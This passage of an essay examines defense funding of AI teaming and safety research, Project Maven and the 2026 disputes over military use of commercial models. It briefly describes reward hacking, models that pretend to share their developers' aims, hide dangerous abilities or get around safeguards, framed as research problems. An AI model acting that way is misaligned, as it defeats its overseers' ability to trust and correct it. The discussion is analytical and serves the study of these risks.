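The calls provide good evidence of mutual enlistment. But a call describes what an agency hopes to fund, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the awards would deepen their analysis. Officials also have to defend their budgets, so they may write some of the military language for their superiors rather than for applicants. An award can also differ greatly from the call behind it. SIMPLEX, for example, was a program for analyzing scientific data, but it helped pay for Berkeley's theory of how robots learn what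 people want.

### A passage from the wrong call

Widder and colleagues also say that SAIL-ON, a DARPA program from March 2019, asked for agents with social skills, but the wording they quote comes from the call for ASIST, the program that later put AI advisers into Minecraft rescue teams. The complaint that AI has made little progress in understanding people, the virtual testbed, and the channels for communicating with human teammates all appear in the ASIST call. DARPA issued it three days after the SAIL-ON call, which may explain the mix-up.

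DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) is about machines that face situations their designers didn't foresee. Some teams would write software that introduces surprises into a familiar task, such as suddenly making sevens wild in poker or changing the objective in chess. Others would build agents to cope with them. The main measure would be how many hands or moves an agent needed to notice the change and respond well. In the last phase, a government team would test the agents on a military task.

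The error barely affects the wider argument, because the quoted passages do come from a DARPA call, and the SAIL-ON call also cites future military uses of AI to justify its research. But Widder and colleagues go on to criticize a program on "open-world novelty" for reducing social skill to matching mental models, which SAIL-ON didn't ask for. The mix-up also obscures an overlap with AI safety, where researchers have long worried about how a system will behave in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

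### Oversight problems in defense and civilian agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential agenda for civilian research, uses a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest route (a side effect), or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. It also has to learn what its owner wants even though the owner can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight).

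Defense agencies were already working on some of these problems. By 2011, the Navy program behind the first trajectory queries had assumed that an expert would be available only occasionally, a problem close to scalable oversight. Army researchers wanted drones to learn without crashing. DARPA's SAIL-ON program dealt with unfamiliar conditions, and in 2021 the agency asked for vehicles, ships and drone swarms that could respond to events "not predicted at design time".

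The Pentagon's Basic Research Office also held a workshop on human-machine teaming in July 2019, which brought together 21 researchers from artificial intelligence, robotics, psychology and neuroscience. Its report, by Laird, Ranganath and Gershman (2019), *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, is useful for comparison because it sets out a research agenda rather than the needs of one program. The participants were concerned that:

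- people readily see humanlike intentions in machines, and so become overconfident in what the machines can do;
- a machine teammate can add to a person's workload if the person has to keep checking it;
- people need to learn a machine's weaknesses and unusual ways of failing;
- designers don't know how much a machine should reveal about its workings, or when more information does harm.

They recommended research on "legible" behavior, which lets a person see early what a machine is about to do. For example, a robot arm might exaggerate its movement toward one of two cups so a person can tell which one it will pick up. They also wanted machines that people could teach and correct through demonstration and ordinary language.

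The report's ideal teammate is J.A.R.V.I.S., the AI assistant in the film *Iron Man*. When the hero wonders aloud whether to keep a project on his private server, the assistant understands that he wants it kept secret. Laird and colleagues emphasize how much the hero trusts the assistant to understand his intentions. They don't discuss an assistant that understands his intentions but works against them.

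The table compares the workshop report and the defense programs described so far with the 2016 agenda and a civilian funding call, Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety.

| Problem | Defense | Civilian AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the designers didn't foresee | SAIL-ON | 2016 agenda |
| People can check only part of the work | Navy program on active transfer learning | 2016 agenda |
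| Nobody can see why the system decided as it did | Explainable AI program, 2019 workshop | 2025 request |
| Someone attacks or tampers with the system | SABER, a 2020 MURI call | 2025 request |
| People trust a machine too much or too little | 2019 workshop, Army and Air Force research | Mostly left to other fields |
| Checking the machine overloads the person | 2019 workshop | Mostly left to other fields |
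| The system earns its score without doing the job | Not a stated aim | Both |
| The system deceives the people overseeing it | Not a stated aim | 2025 request |

The agendas overlap most on machines that are simply unreliable. Defense funders focus more on the person, who may be tired, busy or responsible for several machines at once, while civilian safety researchers focus more on the goals a system might learn in training. Each side could use some of the other's work. For example, a method for detecting deceptive models won't help much if the person who receives its warnings has learned to ignore them.

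Deception wasn't on the civilian list in 2016 either. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents caused by poor design. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking for experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, on whether models can hide dangerous abilities, and on keeping control of a model that tries to get around its safeguards. The difference therefore seems to come more from the arrival of capable language models than from a lasting split between military and civilian research.

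It is harder to tell whether defense agencies have caught up. A 2011 MURI call included deception, but as something for game theorists to model, presumably between human opponents. More recently, SABER has been testing what an enemy could do to AI systems on the battlefield, and the Navy has asked for agents that need little human supervision. Neither is a program on models that mislead their own operators or escape their control. But a broad call such as DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) could cover such work, and secret research wouldn't appear in any public call. The lack of a named program therefore suggests only that the subject isn't a public priority.

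### Refusing military money

In the late 1970s, after finishing his doctorate, Benjamin Kuipers decided never to take military funding. He had been studying how people form mental maps of their surroundings, and the only agency interested in the work wanted to build smart cruise missiles. He switched to AI for medicine. He later taught at the University of Texas at Austin, where Knox and Stone developed TAMER partly with DARPA funding.

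Kuipers accepts that the military pays for valuable research. In *Make Robots Not War*, a Village Voice article from about 2003, he says he has seen colleagues change over several rounds of funding. After a decade or two, he says, "you have become a different person". The first project is completely harmless. When the grant comes up for renewal, and students depend on it, the program officer asks for a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, so the laboratory takes on an application that the military needs. Eventually the professor visits commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field.

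The changes that Widder and colleagues found in the neuroscience calls fit this account, since a scientist who applied for the same fellowship every year would have had reason to write more about soldiers and AI. The research described so far gives the account only mixed support. DAgger, trajectory queries and the Berkeley group's cooperative game all had defense funding but no military setting. Goecks and Waytowich moved from Minecraft to battle planning, but they worked for the Army throughout. A proper test of Kuipers's claim would compare successive proposals from the same laboratories, including some with only civilian funding, because those may also drift toward what their funders want.

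Kuipers has another reason for refusing even harmless projects. He told Trinity News that his refusal is "a testimony", which has to be clear and visible to be useful. If he accepted money for a medical robot but not for a missile, few people would notice the distinction.

Steve Potter, who connected living rat neurons to a robot, also took no military money. He kept a note on his bulletin board, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore, about scientists who accept funds from a body like the Office of Naval Research. According to the note, they are cheating if they know their work will be useless to the funder, and must take responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. This is a good argument against taking the money while privately expecting nothing to come of the work. It is less convincing against researchers who don't know how their work will be used, which is normal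 in basic research. Their responsibility presumably depends on how likely a harmful use is and how much their work contributes to it.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) consider the field as a whole rather than individual projects. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject", someone who benefits from a harmful system and helps to keep it going without controlling it. On this view, even a harmless defense grant strengthens ties between universities and the military and makes them seem normal. They recommend civilian grants, trustworthy foundations and crowdfunding instead. They recognize that students and junior researchers often have little choice, and they advise people who can't avoid military money to look, among other things, for collective ways to "sabotage" military agendas. A researcher who accepted a grant while planning to do that would be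 deceiving the funder, which is harder to defend than openly refusing the money.

They also cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Widder and colleagues, using another source, say defense spending on AI nearly tripled over the same period. The larger increase is in potential value, which can far exceed what an agency pays out. Either way, it was becoming harder for researchers to refuse the money and stay competitive.

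### The case for taking it

Scientists who take defense money often argue that the results belong to everyone. DARPA classed SAIL-ON as basic research and strongly encouraged teams to release their software openly. It expected to place no restrictions on publishing fundamental work, but reserved the right to restrict anything that might reveal how critical military systems perform. Engineers with no connection to the Navy can use DAgger because its inventors published it. A civilian funder might not have paid for the same work at the same time.

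Open publication also limits what refusing military money can achieve. The military can read Kuipers's papers as easily as anyone else's, and Potter knew it might use his. Refusing let them avoid helping the military directly and perhaps influence their colleagues, but it couldn't keep their published ideas out of weapons.

Other defenders point to specific benefits. In the Village Voice article, Captain John Hobday of the Office of Naval Research mentions artificial blood and detectors for chemical attacks. As a student, the Nobel laureate Douglas Osheroff worked on infrared images that helped the Air Force pick out incoming missiles and also gave astronomers a view into the center of the Milky Way. The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed the Reagan-era missile shield but told friends to take its money and do useful physics "instead of seeing it wasted". He assumes that the agency would otherwise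 have spent the money on something worse, and he does not account for the prestige that good scientists can lend to a bad program.

The strongest reason for AI safety researchers to accept defense money is that the military is where mistakes can do the most harm. Armed forces will use AI whether or not these researchers help. A pilot died when operators trusted the Patriot system too much, and research on calibrated trust is supposed to prevent that. *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?*, a letter the education company DeepLearning.AI published after Russia invaded Ukraine, makes a related point. The writer, whose early work on deep learning had DARPA funding, sympathizes with people who want nothing to do with military AI, but he thinks researchers have to face hard questions about it because sometimes "there are no good options".

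Widder and colleagues argue that talk of human-machine teaming reassures people that humans will remain in control, and so makes it easier to automate more weapons. In a 2022 call on trustworthy autonomy, for example, DARPA listed faster missions and less mental effort for the people who supervise the machines among the expected benefits. Research that makes a weapon safer can also lead the military to use it more often. If a better interface halves wrongful attacks per mission, but commanders then order three times as many missions, the total number of wrongful attacks rises by half.

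Safety researchers therefore do more good if the funder is willing to delay a system or keep it out of use because of their findings than if the findings can only improve the display. The F-16 studies are encouraging, because the researchers shared their results with the system's engineers. But none of the defense programs described so far gave its researchers the power to stop a system from going into service. A researcher deciding whether to join one could reasonably ask who will see an unfavorable result, whether the team may publish it, and what the agency did the last time it got one.

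One of the critics has faced the same choice. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this particular study.

### Google and Project Maven

Companies face a similar choice, but their decisions can have more immediate effects because they sell finished technology. Google had a Pentagon contract under Project Maven to develop software to analyze military drone video. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but not all military work. A columnist quoted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* called the decision an "act of moral leadership" and hoped it would start a wider debate about American militarism.

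The protest changed Google's conduct for a time, but Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. The protest didn't stop Maven, and Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military, became the main contractor. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's version a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes on Iran.

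Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia count the campaign as a success because it slowed Google's move toward the military. They are probably right, but slowing one company is a smaller achievement than keeping the technology out of war. When another company can do the work, a refusal mainly changes who does it and when. The other company might also be less careful, although nobody knows whether Google would have built a safer system.

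### Who sets the limits on commercial models

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether to supply the military to the conditions for doing so. In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. He accepted that the military, not companies, should make military decisions, and he didn't rule out autonomous weapons forever, but he argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. On surveillance, he worried that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, faster than the law can adapt.

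Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in either use. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. The Pentagon has a strong argument that elected officials and the law should govern the armed forces, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic. A commander also can't plan an operation around software that a supplier might withdraw. But a company doesn't normally have to sell a product for uses in which it expects failure, and the law may be years behind what a new model can do.

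OpenAI chose a middle course. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract language it published says the models won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This largely leaves the government to decide when the restriction applies, and the relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, is flexible.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and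 excessive reliance on Maven. The headline of a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the account's summary says only that these factors contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. His answer suggests how hard it is for a supplier to check whether a military customer is keeping to the supplier's terms. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone spent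 checking it, or whether they had newer images. A person's approval wouldn't rule out over-reliance on AI, since that person may have approved Maven's recommendation without checking it properly.
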